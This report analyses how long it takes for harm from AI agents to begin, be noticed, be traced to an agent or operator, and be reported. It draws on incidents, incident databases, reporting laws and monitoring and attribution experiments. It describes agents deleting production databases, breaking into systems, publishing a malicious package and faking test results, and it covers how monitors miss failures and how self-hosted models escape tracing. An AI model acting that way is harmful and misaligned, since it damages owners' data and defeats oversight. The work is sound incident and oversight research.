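None of these measurements shows how long ago a harm began. Liu and colleagues describe a bug in librealsense, Intel's software for its depth-sensing cameras. GitHub Copilot had replaced a number with a named constant without defining it, so the program would fail when it reached that line. A maintainer committed the fix just over three weeks later.

The file was a performance test, and the maintainer's note on the fix mentions weekly automated runs. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the test first crashed on day 5, somebody read the error on day 6, and the fix came on day 22. The age of the defect then breaks down as follows:

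fix − merge = (harm − merge) + (detection − harm) + (fix − detection)

22 days = 5 days + 1 day + 16 days

The maintainer fixed the defect 22 days after it was introduced. The harm began on day 5 and was noticed on day 6, so the detection delay was one day. Most of the 22 days went on repair, which is not one of the delays this report covers. If nobody had read the error until day 21, the defect would have been just as old when it was fixed, but the detection delay would have been 16 days. The project's history shows when the defect was introduced and when it was fixed. The dates when the harm began and was noticed are in test logs, bug reports and people's memories, if they can be found at all.

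Some defects never cause harm. Copilot also introduced a weakness into a project called hysteria2 that might have let an attacker run commands, and a later commit removed it. If nobody exploited the weakness before then, it caused no harm, however long it was present. Most of the 484,366 problems that Liu and colleagues counted are even less likely to cause harm, since 89.3% of them are "code smells", signs of poor style or structure that make code harder to maintain. The 22.7% that survived to the final check also vary widely in age, because a problem introduced the day before the check counts the same as one from two years earlier.

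Attribution is easier for code than for most other agent activity. A co-author note in a commit identifies the agent for as long as the project's history exists, whereas a developer may delete the transcript after a month. But the note does not prove who wrote each line. Rahman and colleagues audited 325 pull requests labelled as agent work and judged 67.1% to be the agent's alone, 21.8% to be mixed and 6.2% to be a person's, with the rest unclear. Comparisons of agent and human code that rely on these notes also count unlabelled agent code as human, which would tend to make the two groups look more alike than they are.

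Reviewing code before it is merged gives people a chance to catch a defect before it causes harm. Xia and Miller found that the extra maintenance a project's agent code needed was about 6% higher for each additional 10 percentage points of changes the project merged without review. Projects that skip review may be careless in other ways too, so review may account for only part of the difference.

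### Attacks with a person behind the agent

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity by users of Claude Code, its coding agent. It spent about ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts and notifying affected organisations. On 13 November it publicly reported an espionage campaign against roughly thirty targets, a small number of which the attackers had broken into. Anthropic estimated that the agent had done 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions. It attributed the campaign with high confidence to a group backed by the Chinese state.

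Anthropic traced the activity to the agent almost immediately because it found the activity in its own service. The user accounts also gave it an early lead on the operator, here the attackers who ran the agent. But an account provides only a name and a payment method, so Anthropic had to judge from the attackers' methods and targets that a state was behind the accounts. It announced that judgement about two months after first detecting the activity. Its public report begins with its own discovery, so outsiders cannot calculate how long the attackers had been inside any of the targets.

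An organisation that the attackers broke into would probably have followed these steps in the reverse order. Its security staff might recognise a group's methods without suspecting that an agent was issuing the commands. If so, they would have attributed the attack to its sponsor first, and to the agent only when Anthropic told them. The attribution delay for an attack therefore needs two end dates, one for when the agent is identified and one for when the people who directed it are identified.

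The Binance theft makes it harder to say who the operator is. In late October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange, and The Record reported in November that the FBI blamed North Korea. According to Futurism's account of Binance's investigation, the preparation took months and included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. The tool was one of Binance's own, according to the security executive Ori Segal in The Jerusalem Post. He considers it the only new element and thinks the other steps needed no AI.

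If investigators had traced the tool's actions only as far as its operator, they would have reached the victim, because the attackers had hijacked the victim's AI. Segal's point also affects the action time. People did the months of interviews and other groundwork, so under a rule that counts only agents' actions, the action time starts when the hijacked tool first did something for the attackers. Counting from the start of the preparation would measure the whole crime and make the agent's part look far slower than it was. A loss of that size is hard to overlook, but the earlier hijacking may have gone unnoticed for much longer.

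### Why sudden losses dominate the news

The PocketOS and Replit cases are weak evidence that agents generally do harm at once and that owners notice almost immediately, because these cases became known partly through their speed. A missing database stops a business, the owner was using the agent at the time and can name it, and a disaster that takes nine seconds attracts press coverage. If an agent sets prices slightly too low for a year, no single event alerts the owner, who may blame a bad market for the result.

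Press reports would show an accurate mix of sudden and slow losses caused by agents only if the press were about equally likely to report both kinds, which seems very unlikely. In an invented example, agents cause 100 sudden losses and 100 slow ones, and the press reports 20 of the sudden losses and one of the slow ones. About 95% of the reported losses would then be sudden, although the true share is half.

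Cases that were discovered in other ways can test whether people notice harm from agents quickly. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) notes that one of the intrusions Anthropic found by searching its own transcripts had gone undetected for months, so people don't always notice such harm quickly. Because that agent was taking part in a hacking test, the case doesn't establish how common long delays are among ordinary users.

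The code studies selected projects and commits before the fate of each line was known, so dramatic failures were no more likely to be included than dull ones. The samples contain many changes made weeks or months after the merge. However, the studies measured the time until code was edited, while press reports, though biased, describe actual losses.

When an agent deletes data that a business uses constantly, the harm starts at once and the owner notices within minutes or hours. If the PocketOS agent had instead deleted an archive that staff open once a year, the delay between action and harm would still have been nine seconds, but the detection delay might have been months. By then, somebody might well have blamed a colleague, and the press would not have reported the agent's role.

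Many sudden losses don't reach the press either. Crane and Lemkin were both founders who complained on X, and the heads of the companies involved answered them publicly. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a post on Railway's support forum, the user johanstivenrengifo described asking Railway's built-in agent to look into a connection error. The agent deleted the database and its disk, which held about 400 MB of backups from a production system, and left an empty replacement. Nobody replied, and the user eventually marked the post as solved. The user gave no time for the deletion and did not say whether the data was recovered.

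## What incident collections and reporting rules record about time

Some accounts of agent failures, like the forum post about the deleted Railway database, give no times. Public collections of AI incidents have more information because they can gather several accounts of one event, but they usually store only one date for the incident itself. Some new laws require companies to report incidents by a deadline, which is counted only from when the company knows that something has happened.

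### One date per incident

The AI Incident Database records a publication date and a download date for each article about an incident, but only one date for the incident itself. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to use the date of the harmful event if possible. Failing that, they use the first harm in an ongoing episode, then the earliest event in a connected series, then the date of a lawsuit, complaint, recall or investigation, then the first public report, and finally the publication date of the article on which the record is based. Neither the submission form nor the incident record has a field for detection or attribution.

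The same field can therefore record when the agent acted in one entry, when the harm began in another and when a report was published in a third. For the billing incident, an editor could reasonably enter 2 March, when the agent changed the pricing rule, or 5 March, when the company first overcharged someone. If the company had released no dates and a newspaper reported the incident on 10 April, the editor might enter 10 April. Under the guide, editors should explain some fallback dates in a note, so a researcher could separate at least some of these records by reading the notes.

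The database also has a chart called "Reporting Lag". The AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* page defines the lag as the gap between the incident date and the publication of the first report. If the incident date is an action time, and the first report appears after somebody has traced the harm to an agent, then

reporting lag = action-to-harm delay + detection delay + attribution delay + reporting delay

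A lag of 100 days could consist almost entirely of any one of the four. If the incident date is the date the harm began, the lag excludes the first of them. If the editor used the publication date of the first report instead, the lag is zero, however long the actual delay was. Editors have to use that date when nobody recorded or disclosed when the incident began. This is probably true of many slow incidents, so the chart likely makes discovery look faster than it was.

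The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor has similar gaps. OECD's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT Deep Research Agent Enables Gmail Data Theft* describes a flaw in an OpenAI research agent that could have leaked users' email. The entry's text says that researchers at the security firm Radware found the flaw and told OpenAI, which then fixed it, but gives no date for any of these steps. It also states that no theft was confirmed, so there may have been no harm whose start could be dated. OECD's *Autonomous AI Agents Cause Data Breaches and Accelerate Cyberattacks* (2026) describes attacks that were still under way, so its date of 17 July falls partway through them.

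| Entry | Date of the incident | What the date marks | Delays it yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS deletion (AI Incident Database) | Day of the deletion | Action and harm together | Action to harm, to within a day |
| Anthropic's malicious package (AI Incident Database) | 30 July 2026 | Anthropic's disclosure | None |
| ChatGPT Deep Research flaw (OECD) | None in the text | Nothing | None |
| Agent cyberattacks (OECD) | 17 July 2026 | A point during the attacks | None |

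Under the fallback, the entry for the malicious package would have a reporting lag of zero or close to it, although the disclosure came between one and seventeen weeks after the agent's run.

Both collections are more useful as indexes to fuller accounts, but they are incomplete. Atherton told TIME that journalists cover only some real incidents and that not all of those reach the database. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), which charts the database's annual totals, warns that the totals for past years keep changing. A count for recent months may therefore be low partly because some incidents have not been entered yet.

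### What an investigator would need

Ezell and colleagues point out that both collections draw on news articles and lack agents' logs and details of the tools the agents used. They want developers and operators to keep these logs and details for investigators, along with documentation of the system and of changes to it. They chose this information to help find the causes of incidents, but some of it would also help to date the four moments.

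| Moment | Most useful item on the list | What it would show in the billing case |
|---|---|---|
| Action time | Timestamped record of the agent's actions | When the agent changed the pricing rule |
| Harm onset | State of the tool before, during and after use | That the new rule was in place, but not when the first wrong bill went out |
| Detection | None | Nothing about when the staff understood the complaint |
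| Attribution | Session and user identifiers | Which run made the change, but not when the engineer found it |

The time of detection is missing because people do the detecting. An agent's log can show that an alert fired, but a support ticket, a complaint or a message between colleagues is more likely to show when somebody understood it. A company that kept every transcript but deleted its support tickets after a month could know to the second when the agent acted and still be unable to calculate the detection delay.

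Identifiers can make attribution much faster for some people than for others. Ezell and colleagues note that users who report a problem to OpenAI can include a conversation ID, which the company can use to find the relevant logs. It might then take minutes to trace the harm to a run. A website owner who finds strange edits has no conversation ID to send, so the identifier is little help to the outsiders for whom attribution has taken longest.

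A record of system changes can show when a possible cause occurred without proving that it caused the harm. Ezell and colleagues give the example of an update on 25 April 2025 that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI could say only that several changes to training might have combined to produce the behaviour. An investigator who measures time from such an update would know the exact date but still be unsure of the cause.

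They also suggest keeping logs longer when agents do riskier work, such as helping users with financial decisions, even if nobody has reported an incident. This would help especially when harm takes a long time to notice, since a 30-day limit may erase the transcript before anyone complains.

### Cyera's collection of 188 cases

Halamish and Tokarev (2026) compiled *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a collection on damage by agents published by the data security company Cyera. They started with 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, from sources that included the AI Incident Database, OECD trackers, the security press and online discussion threads. After sorting the records with a series of prompts to Claude Opus 4.7 and reviewing the results by hand, they had 344 cases relevant to businesses. They report that in 188 of these, an AI system harmed an organisation with no outside attacker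 involved.

The article also describes the 188 as cases that involved companies' production environments, which is a different criterion. Its three categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, a total of 218, which matches neither 188 nor 344. Some incidents may belong to two categories, or the categories may cover a different selection, but Halamish and Tokarev don't explain the difference. They also give no figure for how often the human reviewers overruled Claude.

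The article reports no delays, but a few of its examples include how long the harm lasted: an agent stuck in a loop made 2.3 million requests to a paid service over one weekend, a coding agent spent $4,200 in three hours, and a trading agent lost 62% of its capital in 17 days. If the first agent's owner stopped it on noticing the loop, the detection delay was at most a weekend. The trading agent's owner may have watched the losses every day and let the agent continue, in which case the 17 days include almost no detection delay.

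The collection probably over-represents sudden losses, as press coverage does. It has 65 deletions but only 23 "silent integrity failures", in which, for example, an agent invents records or hides broken code behind fake test results. One would expect the silent failures to take longest to detect. Halamish and Tokarev think that many data leaks and excessive permissions go unreported, sometimes because the organisation never notices them.

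Like the OECD's Replit entry, the article gives an outdated estimate of a loss. It states that PocketOS permanently lost some recent data, although the founder had announced a month earlier that the data had been recovered.

Cyera sells security controls for AI agents, so it benefits if damage from agents looks common and hard to catch. Its *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026), which begins with the attack on Hugging Face, belongs to a series of posts written for the launch of its product Agent Guardian. The May article had already argued that security controls should act while an agent is working and not rely on alerts afterwards. Cyera's commercial interest is a reason to check the totals, but not to dismiss the cases, several of which come from public bug reports.

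Cyera has not published enough to calculate a "median time to detect". Such a figure needs a starting event, a named observer and a rule for selecting cases. Without these, a published median for agent incidents is unsupported.

### Why dwell time is a poor benchmark

For ordinary computer intrusions, the full edition of Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) gives the median dwell time (from compromise to detection) and states its method. It covers Mandiant's 2025 investigations and gives separate medians according to who told the victim about the intrusion.

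| How the victim found out | Share of investigations | Median dwell time |
|---|---|---|
| Its own staff or security tools | 52% | 9 days |
| An outside organisation | 34% | 25 days |
| The attacker | 14% | 7 days |
| All investigations | 100% | 14 days |

A chart in the same report gives 26 days for outside organisations. Victims learned of 41.5% of all the intrusions within a week, but 11.6% lasted more than six months.

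These figures are hard to compare with the agent cases because Mandiant measures how long a victim takes to discover a break-in. Hugging Face's roughly two days would be well under the median, and the six to eight months that Anthropic took to find its January incident would be among the slowest detections. But Anthropic ran the agent, so that delay is little evidence of how well the organisations its agent broke into were monitoring their own systems. Dwell time is also counted from a break-in, whereas companies usually give their agents access on purpose.

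People were also behind the vast majority of the intrusions in Mandiant's figures. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, writes that the firm does not regard 2025 as the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. Many of the attackers planned when the victim would find out. The seven-day median for attackers who announce themselves mostly reflects when they choose to demand money, which an agent that deletes a database by mistake would not do.

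The overall median also changes when the mix of cases changes. It rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025, and Mandiant attributes most of the increase to long-running espionage and to North Koreans who took remote IT jobs under false identities. Both groups had a median dwell time of 122 days. The overall median could therefore have risen even if defenders spotted every kind of intruder as quickly as before. A median for agent incidents would be at least as sensitive to the mix of cases, because a single search of old transcripts can add several delays of many months at once.

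The North Korean workers are probably the closest human parallel, because they too had permission to be on the system. Their figure of 122 days suggests that misconduct by somebody with legitimate access can go unnoticed for months. But the workers were trying to stay hidden, and most of the agents that deleted data or wrote faulty code were not, so the figure doesn't predict how long harm from agents will go unnoticed.

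### Deadlines that begin with awareness

Laws could produce better records than news coverage, because they can require companies to supply information that journalists never see. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that AI incident reporting was not yet in wide use. Four sets of rules now impose reporting deadlines, although they are at different stages.

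| Rule | Deadline for the first report | When the clock starts | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident | Originally due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone the high-risk rules |
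| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved | Voluntary, in effect for companies that have signed |
| California, SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers the incident | In force since 1 January 2026 |
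| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident has occurred | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Article 73 covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring. The planned postponement would delay the main requirements for many of these systems until December 2027, so the article probably has little practical effect yet. The Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the code of practice explains how they can do this. That duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. The California and New York laws apply to developers of the largest models.

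All four clocks start from what a company knows, so they limit the reporting delay but not the time before the company found out. If a 15-day rule had covered the billing error, the report would have been due by 4 April, because the company accepted on 20 March that its bills were wrong. If no customer had complained and the company had noticed only on 20 September, the report would have been due by 5 October. A report on either date would have met the deadline, although in the second case the company would have been overcharging people for more than six months before it noticed.

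The wording also determines whether the attribution delay counts toward the reporting deadline. Under the code of practice, the reporting period starts once the developer knows that its model was involved. OpenAI linked the Hugging Face attack to its agents on 20 July 2026. If that attack counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, a report on 25 July, two weeks after the first loss of data, would have met the five-day deadline. The five days would not have included the week in which Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it.

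Article 73 of the EU AI Act is stricter as written. A provider must report a serious incident immediately after establishing a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident, even if it is still investigating. But the Act defines a serious incident as one that an AI system directly or indirectly leads to. A company that knows about the harm but does not know that an AI system contributed could argue that it is not yet aware of a serious incident.

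A deadline of this kind gives companies little reason to look for incidents. A developer that searches its transcripts and finds an old intrusion may have to report it within days, but it would have nothing to report if it had never searched. Reducing the advantage of not searching requires other rules, such as rules on monitoring.

Some reporting deadlines may never start to run, even when the developer knows that something dangerous has happened. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, argue that the EU Act and the California law mostly require harm to have occurred before a company must report. A developer may see its model do something dangerous but be unable to see the consequences, because they happen on somebody else's systems. The paper identifies one exception in the California law, for a model that deceives its developer to get around controls.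 The World Health Organization's rules, by contrast, require countries to report even a single case of smallpox. A similar rule for agents could start the deadline at the dangerous action and allow a report before any harm occurs.

These rules also work poorly for gradual harm, because they are written for distinct events with a beginning. Gomez and colleagues tested their own reporting criteria on ten incidents. The criteria worked reliably for severe incidents with a clear start, but less well for harm that accumulated from many small interactions. They suggest adopting the method banks use for fraud, which is to compare losses with a normal level and act when they exceed a set tolerance. For an agent that makes slightly bad decisions every day, such a rule would give the company a definite date on which to act, although the harm would have started earlier.

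The deadlines also apply only to notifying the authorities, not the people harmed or the public, and California exempts developers' incident reports from its public records law. Google could have reported its cases promptly to a regulator even though it waited seven to eleven weeks to confirm them publicly. Even when outsiders know a report exists, as with OpenAI's report on DseWiki, they cannot calculate the reporting delay if the regulator does not disclose the date.

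Regulators may not receive the missing dates either. California's law requires the date of the incident. The code of practice requires its start and end dates, or the best available estimates, and the chain of events that led to it. Neither has a separate entry for when the developer first noticed the harm or traced it to its model. A regulator could use the required dates to calculate the time from incident to report, a combined figure like the AI Incident Database's reporting lag. Under the code, it might also find the other dates in the chain of events, if the developer included them.

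## Experiments on noticing agent failures and tracing their source

Regulators and incident collections often lack the dates when harm was noticed and traced to an agent. But researchers who stage a failure know when the agent acted, what harm followed and, in some designs, which step caused it, so they can time or score each attempt to notice the failure or trace its source.

### Detection within seconds of the action

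In *AIR*, Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) built an incident-response system into the agent's working loop. A developer writes rules in plain language, each with a tool that triggers it, a condition to check and a repair. Under one rule, the agent checks after each run of Python code whether it has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder. If so, it deletes the copy, confirms that no other sensitive files are exposed and ends the task. It then writes a new rule to block similar plans in future.

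The tests used three agents running GPT-5. One wrote code, one did household tasks in a simulator and one used a web browser. Xiao and colleagues gave them risky tasks and judged by hand which tasks had led to an incident.

| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Check | Response | Writing a new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 567 | 542 (96%) | 6.9 s | 10.5 s | 49 s |
| Household | 143 | 143 (100%) | 8.6 s | 22.2 s | 94 s |
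| Browser | 47 | 44 (94%) | 11.7 s | 25.9 s | 36 s |

The check starts only after a step finishes, so the harm has already begun by then. The code agent's tasks took about 10 seconds on average, so its typical detection delay is between 7 and 17 seconds. The attribution delay is zero because the check happens within the run that caused the harm.

Xiao and colleagues warn that these times are not comparable with dwell time, because AIR measures the time taken by a single check after a single step, not the length of a whole break-in.

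Fast detection also did not make the damage reversible. In 18 of the code agent's 25 risk categories, such as deleting files or posting them online, the agent could not restore the original state. The owner of PocketOS had the same problem, even though he noticed within ten minutes that his database had been deleted.

The detection rates were high partly because the researchers based the rules on the test sets' own descriptions of each risk, so the agent knew what kind of harm to look for. When GPT-5 wrote the rules from a few examples, the code agent's detection rate fell to 85% and the browser agent's to 89%. There were no false alarms on 85 safe tasks, but with a sample of that size the true rate could be as high as about 3.5%. The checks also made safe tasks take 40 to 44% longer.

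Failures that nobody has described in advance are harder to detect. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) studied agents that left a customer-service task unfinished but ended with a fluent reply and no error. The paper's monitor compares a model's internal activity with its activity in successful runs. Given one failed and one successful run, it ranks the failed run as more suspicious about 79% of the time. Another language model, asked to judge the same runs, called 99% of them failures.

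Even a fairly good monitor produces mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Naagarajan and Streif calculate that if 1% of runs fail and the monitor flags 10% of successful runs, only 6% of alerts would be real. This implies that the monitor catches about 63% of failures. Out of 10,000 runs, it would flag about 63 of the 100 failures and 990 of the 9,900 successes. Scoring a run takes about a millisecond, but at five minutes per alert people would need 88 hours to review them all, so a real failure could go unrecognised for days.

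Anthropic replayed its own incidents past its monitors, which caught some and missed others.

### Tracing an agent to its operator with a marker

AIR's checks work only for someone who controls the agent. Chocron and colleagues designed a protocol for outsiders. An authorised party places a marker, a distinctive piece of content, where the agent will read it, and the vendor that hosts the model then searches its logs for the marker. The simplest version assumes that the operator is not trying to avoid being traced.

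Suppose a retailer's agent, told to reduce cancellations, starts harassing a customer with dozens of messages a day. The customer complains to the messaging platform, whose abuse team has an arrangement with the main model vendors.

1. At 10:02 the abuse team answers the agent from the customer's side of the conversation and includes a random reference code. The agent passes the message to its model, and the vendor's log records it.
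2. The team sends each vendor the code and a short time window, from 10:01 to 10:03.
3. Each vendor searches the text that its models received in those two minutes. One vendor finds the code in a single session.
4. The session belongs to the retailer's account. The vendor can warn the retailer or suspend the account, and can disclose who holds it if the law requires.

This identifies both the operator and the run, without the vendor ever showing the platform anyone else's conversations. It does not identify the step that went wrong. The session it identifies is the one that read the code, so the abuse team still has to establish that the same agent sent the earlier messages.

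Search time depends on how many sessions were active in the window, not on the size of the whole log. If the vendor keeps 30 days of logs and traffic is even, a two-minute window contains 1/21,600 of the logs. Chocron and colleagues also found that searching the text as tokens, the units models process, was about twice as fast as searching it character by character.

In tests, the search recovered every code planted in conversations and in the server responses of hacking exercises. Whether a code reaches the model depends on its location and on how the agent's software processes the content first. Some software shortens web pages or turns speech into text, which can alter or remove the code. Among 30 kinds of marker on web pages, the best eight each survived more than 60% of the time, even when a language model extracted the page's content first.

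For agents that reword what they read, the protocol can use a combination of ordinary properties instead, such as a caller's mood, topic and habits of speech. When each marked conversation had five such properties and a match required at least three, the search found 96.4% of the marked conversations and wrongly matched 1.5% of unmarked ones. If 100,000 conversations were active in the window, the vendor would get about 1,500 false matches along with the right one. A stricter threshold would reduce that number but miss more of the marked conversations. The protocol returns a ranked list for people to review, and in this case the review could take far longer than the search.

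The protocol has three main requirements:

- **A hosted model.** An operator who runs the model on their own machines leaves no vendor log to search.
- **Retained logs.** A customer whose agreement says that the vendor keeps nothing is equally untraceable.
- **An agent that is still active.** It must read the marker after somebody has placed it.

The last requirement conflicts with stopping the harm. Hugging Face probably shut its intruders out within hours of noticing them. To use a marker, it would have had to leave them inside until they read it. The method would have suited the German wiki better, because agents kept returning to it for weeks. But the moderator had no known reason in early June to suspect AI agents, and the vendor would have had to search its own training and test runs as well as its customers' accounts.

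No vendor took part in the tests. The researchers searched collections they had assembled, including about 180,000 unmarked synthetic conversations. The results show that a vendor could find a marker, but not how quickly a vendor would answer an outside request.

### Naming the agent and naming the step

Investigators who have a transcript still need to find where the run went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model could name the responsible agent and the decisive step in 184 failures, collected from 127 systems in which several agents take turns on a task. The operator and the run are already known in these cases, so the problem is much narrower than finding out whose agent attacked a website.

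They define the decisive step as the earliest one where correcting a mistake would have saved the task:

*t\** = the smallest *t* for which correcting step *t* turns failure into success

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. One agent retrieved the correct table at step 12, and another overlooked a film in it at step 16. Step 16 is the decisive step, but the error became visible only at step 19, when the wrong total appeared.

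Naming the agent that caused a failure is easier than naming the step, because one agent may take many steps. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a method can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent.

Zhang and colleagues identified the agent responsible for a failure most accurately, 53.5% of the time, by giving GPT-4o the whole transcript at once. This method was worse than random guessing at finding the step where the mistake occurred. They got their best result for the step, 14.2%, by having the model read one step at a time and stop at the first apparent mistake.

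Later methods do much better. Deng and colleagues first map which steps used information from earlier ones, then follow the error back through those links. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar map but starts from a user's complaint or, if there is none, from the failure itself. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a small program on labelled failures to rank the steps of a run by their wording.

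| Method | Failures tested | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best of three | 184 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Deng and colleagues | The same 184 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Jiang and colleagues | The 126 from automatically built systems, mostly short | Not reported | 44.4% |
| Duan and colleagues, planted errors | 6,257 | 85.1% (multi-agent systems only) | 90.9% |
| Duan and colleagues, natural failures | 218 | Not reported | 27.1% |

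The first two rows are not quite comparable, because Zhang and colleagues weighted short and long runs equally, while Deng and colleagues pooled all the cases, most of which are short. The improvement is still large, but it mostly disappears in long runs. Deng and colleagues' step accuracy was only 17.2% in runs of 33 to 130 steps. By comparison, the run in which Claude published a malicious package had 1,881 actions.

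The 27.1% is a better guide to real incidents than the 90.9%, which comes from errors that researchers inserted on purpose. Part of the gap is due to length, since the runs with planted errors had about six candidate steps on average and the natural failures had 27. The program may also have recognised planted errors partly by the form of the text, since it still found 86.8% of them with the content words masked. On agent systems it had not seen in training, it found the step 49.0% of the time, slightly below the 49.4% it would have scored by always guessing the last step.

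Jiang and colleagues' other test is closer to the billing example, because it starts from a complaint. In 50 runs of telecoms agents where a user had pointed out a mistake, their method found at least one true cause 47% of the time, but only about a fifth of the steps it named were true causes. They also tried five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, and stronger ones were not clearly better at the task, though models released since then may be.

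Some failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed customer-service runs and could verify such a step in only 11% of them. In the rest, the agent had given up while the task was still possible, and the "correct" answer was by convention the point where it stopped. On three of their test sets, always choosing the last step gave the correct answer 67 to 96% of the time.

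This matters more when an agent causes harm by failing to act than in incidents like a deleted database, where one action does the damage and the log records it. After a failure to act, an attribution delay measured "to the step" might never end, however good the records are.

### The delays that experiments leave out

In all these experiments, the evidence is already in one place and somebody is looking at it. AIR checks the agent from inside its run. In the marker tests, the researchers acted as both the authorised party and the vendor. The step-finding methods start with the complete transcript of a run known to have failed.

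| Task | Time in experiments | Time in a real incident |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising what an agent has done | 7 to 12 seconds | About 8 days at OpenAI, from the alert of 27 June to the discovery of the compromised server |
| Identifying the operator | One search of a short log window | About 7 days at Hugging Face |
| Finding the step or agent responsible | About 9 milliseconds by program, 27 minutes by hand | 7 to 44 days for the agent behind the Hugging Face upload |

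The 27 minutes is an average from Zhang and colleagues' study, in which three experts spent 84 hours labelling the 184 failures. They were unsure about 15 to 30% of their first answers and settled those by discussion. Half an hour of expert reading is short compared with a week, so a program that finds the step instantly would hardly shorten the attribution delay in a single incident.

Hugging Face spent most of the week finding out whom to ask. Once the company compared findings with OpenAI, they had the answer the same day, so faster searching could have saved only part of that last day. A marker might have saved more time, because Hugging Face could have sent the same precise question to every large vendor without knowing which was involved. That would have required vendors to accept such requests and have staff who answer them promptly.

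Automation helps more when there are many incidents or transcripts. Anthropic's wide search flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer reading. Reading them at the experts' pace would take over four million hours. But sending more cases to people can lengthen the queue. Chocron and colleagues compare this with the US standards agency NIST, which adds details to public reports of software flaws. NIST processed nearly 42,000 reports in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and its backlog still grew.

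People also need time to decide what a finding means. When OpenAI's responders traced the alert of 27 June to its source, they had most of what these experiments are meant to provide, but they still let the run continue.

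## How to measure each delay the same way across incidents

Researchers who stage a failure decide in advance which action the delay is measured from and who has to notice. In real incidents, whoever writes the account decides, and companies choose differently. At Hugging Face, three minutes passed between an upload and a data leak, while Anthropic took six months or more to find a break-in. Both are called delays, but the first ends when the data leaks and the second ends when the company discovers the break-in.

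The following procedure is a proposal for making the decisions the same way each time. It is not an established standard.

1. Write down what counts as harm before looking at any dates.
2. Take as the action the agent's last action that was sufficient for the harm, meaning that the harm would follow even if the agent did nothing more. Record the earliest contributing action separately.
3. Name the observer whose detection counts.
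4. State the level of attribution: some AI agent, its operator, the run or the step.
5. Enter each moment as an earliest and a latest possible time, with the source and the date of coding.

In the billing example, the last sufficient action is the edit of 2 March, because the software would have overcharged customers from 5 March whatever the agent did next. Coders will usually find one such action, and a log will usually record it.

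The earliest contributing action is harder to identify. OpenAI's table of events begins on 20 April, when agents first wrote a file to its package server, nearly 82 days before Hugging Face lost any data. A workable rule is to count an earlier action only if the records connect it to the harm without a break. Under that rule, the earliest contributing action in the Hugging Face incident dates to 8 July.

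Counting from the last sufficient action makes the action-to-harm delay short almost by definition. When an agent breaks into a system, the break-in is both the action and the harm, so the delay is zero. The time from the earliest contributing action to the harm better shows how long somebody had to step in, so the procedure includes both measurements.

The date on which an incident is coded matters because published accounts of it improve over time. On 29 July, Fortune (2026) dated the start of the Hugging Face attack to 9 July and warned that key dates were still missing. Four weeks later, OpenAI's report dated the relevant events from 8 July.

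### The main incidents in one table

In the table below, harm means the first unauthorised access, change, exposure or loss affecting somebody's data or systems, except for systems that their owner set up to be attacked. Delays between two calendar dates are in whole days, so they could be off by almost a day in either direction.

| Incident (observer) | Earliest contributing action to harm | Last sufficient action to harm | Detection delay | Attribution delay (level) |
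|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion (Hugging Face) | 3 days 4.5 hours | 0 to 3 minutes | 0 to 2 days 10 hours | 6 days 10 hours to 9 days 19 hours (operator) |
| OpenAI's package server, June (OpenAI) | Unknown | 0 | Up to 28 hours, or 9 days | 0, or about −8 days (evaluation) |
| DseWiki (moderator) | 0 or 13 days | 0 | 9 days | 94 days in public, probably 19 in private (operator) |
| Anthropic, January (Anthropic) | At most about 2 days | 0 | 182 to 242 days | 0 (run) |
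| Anthropic, April (Anthropic) | At most about 2 days | 0 | 85 to 114 days | 0 (run) |
| Malicious package (PyPI) | At most about 2 days | Under 1 hour | Under 1 hour | 1 to 114 days (run) |
| Google, May (Google) | Unknown | 0 | 1 to 3 months | 0 (run) |
| Meta (Meta) | Unknown | 0 | Unknown | Unknown |
| AISI (AISI) | No harm known by 4 August | No harm known by 4 August | 2¼ to 3½ days from action to detection | Minutes (run) |
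| PocketOS (owner) | Unknown | 0 to 9 seconds | Under 10 minutes | About 0 (agent) |
| Replit (owner) | Unknown | 0 | Unknown | 0, with confirmation 2 days later (agent) |
| Espionage through Claude Code (Anthropic) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | About 0 (agent), up to 2 months (sponsor) |
| *The Challenge Sverige* | Attribution withdrawn | None | None | None |

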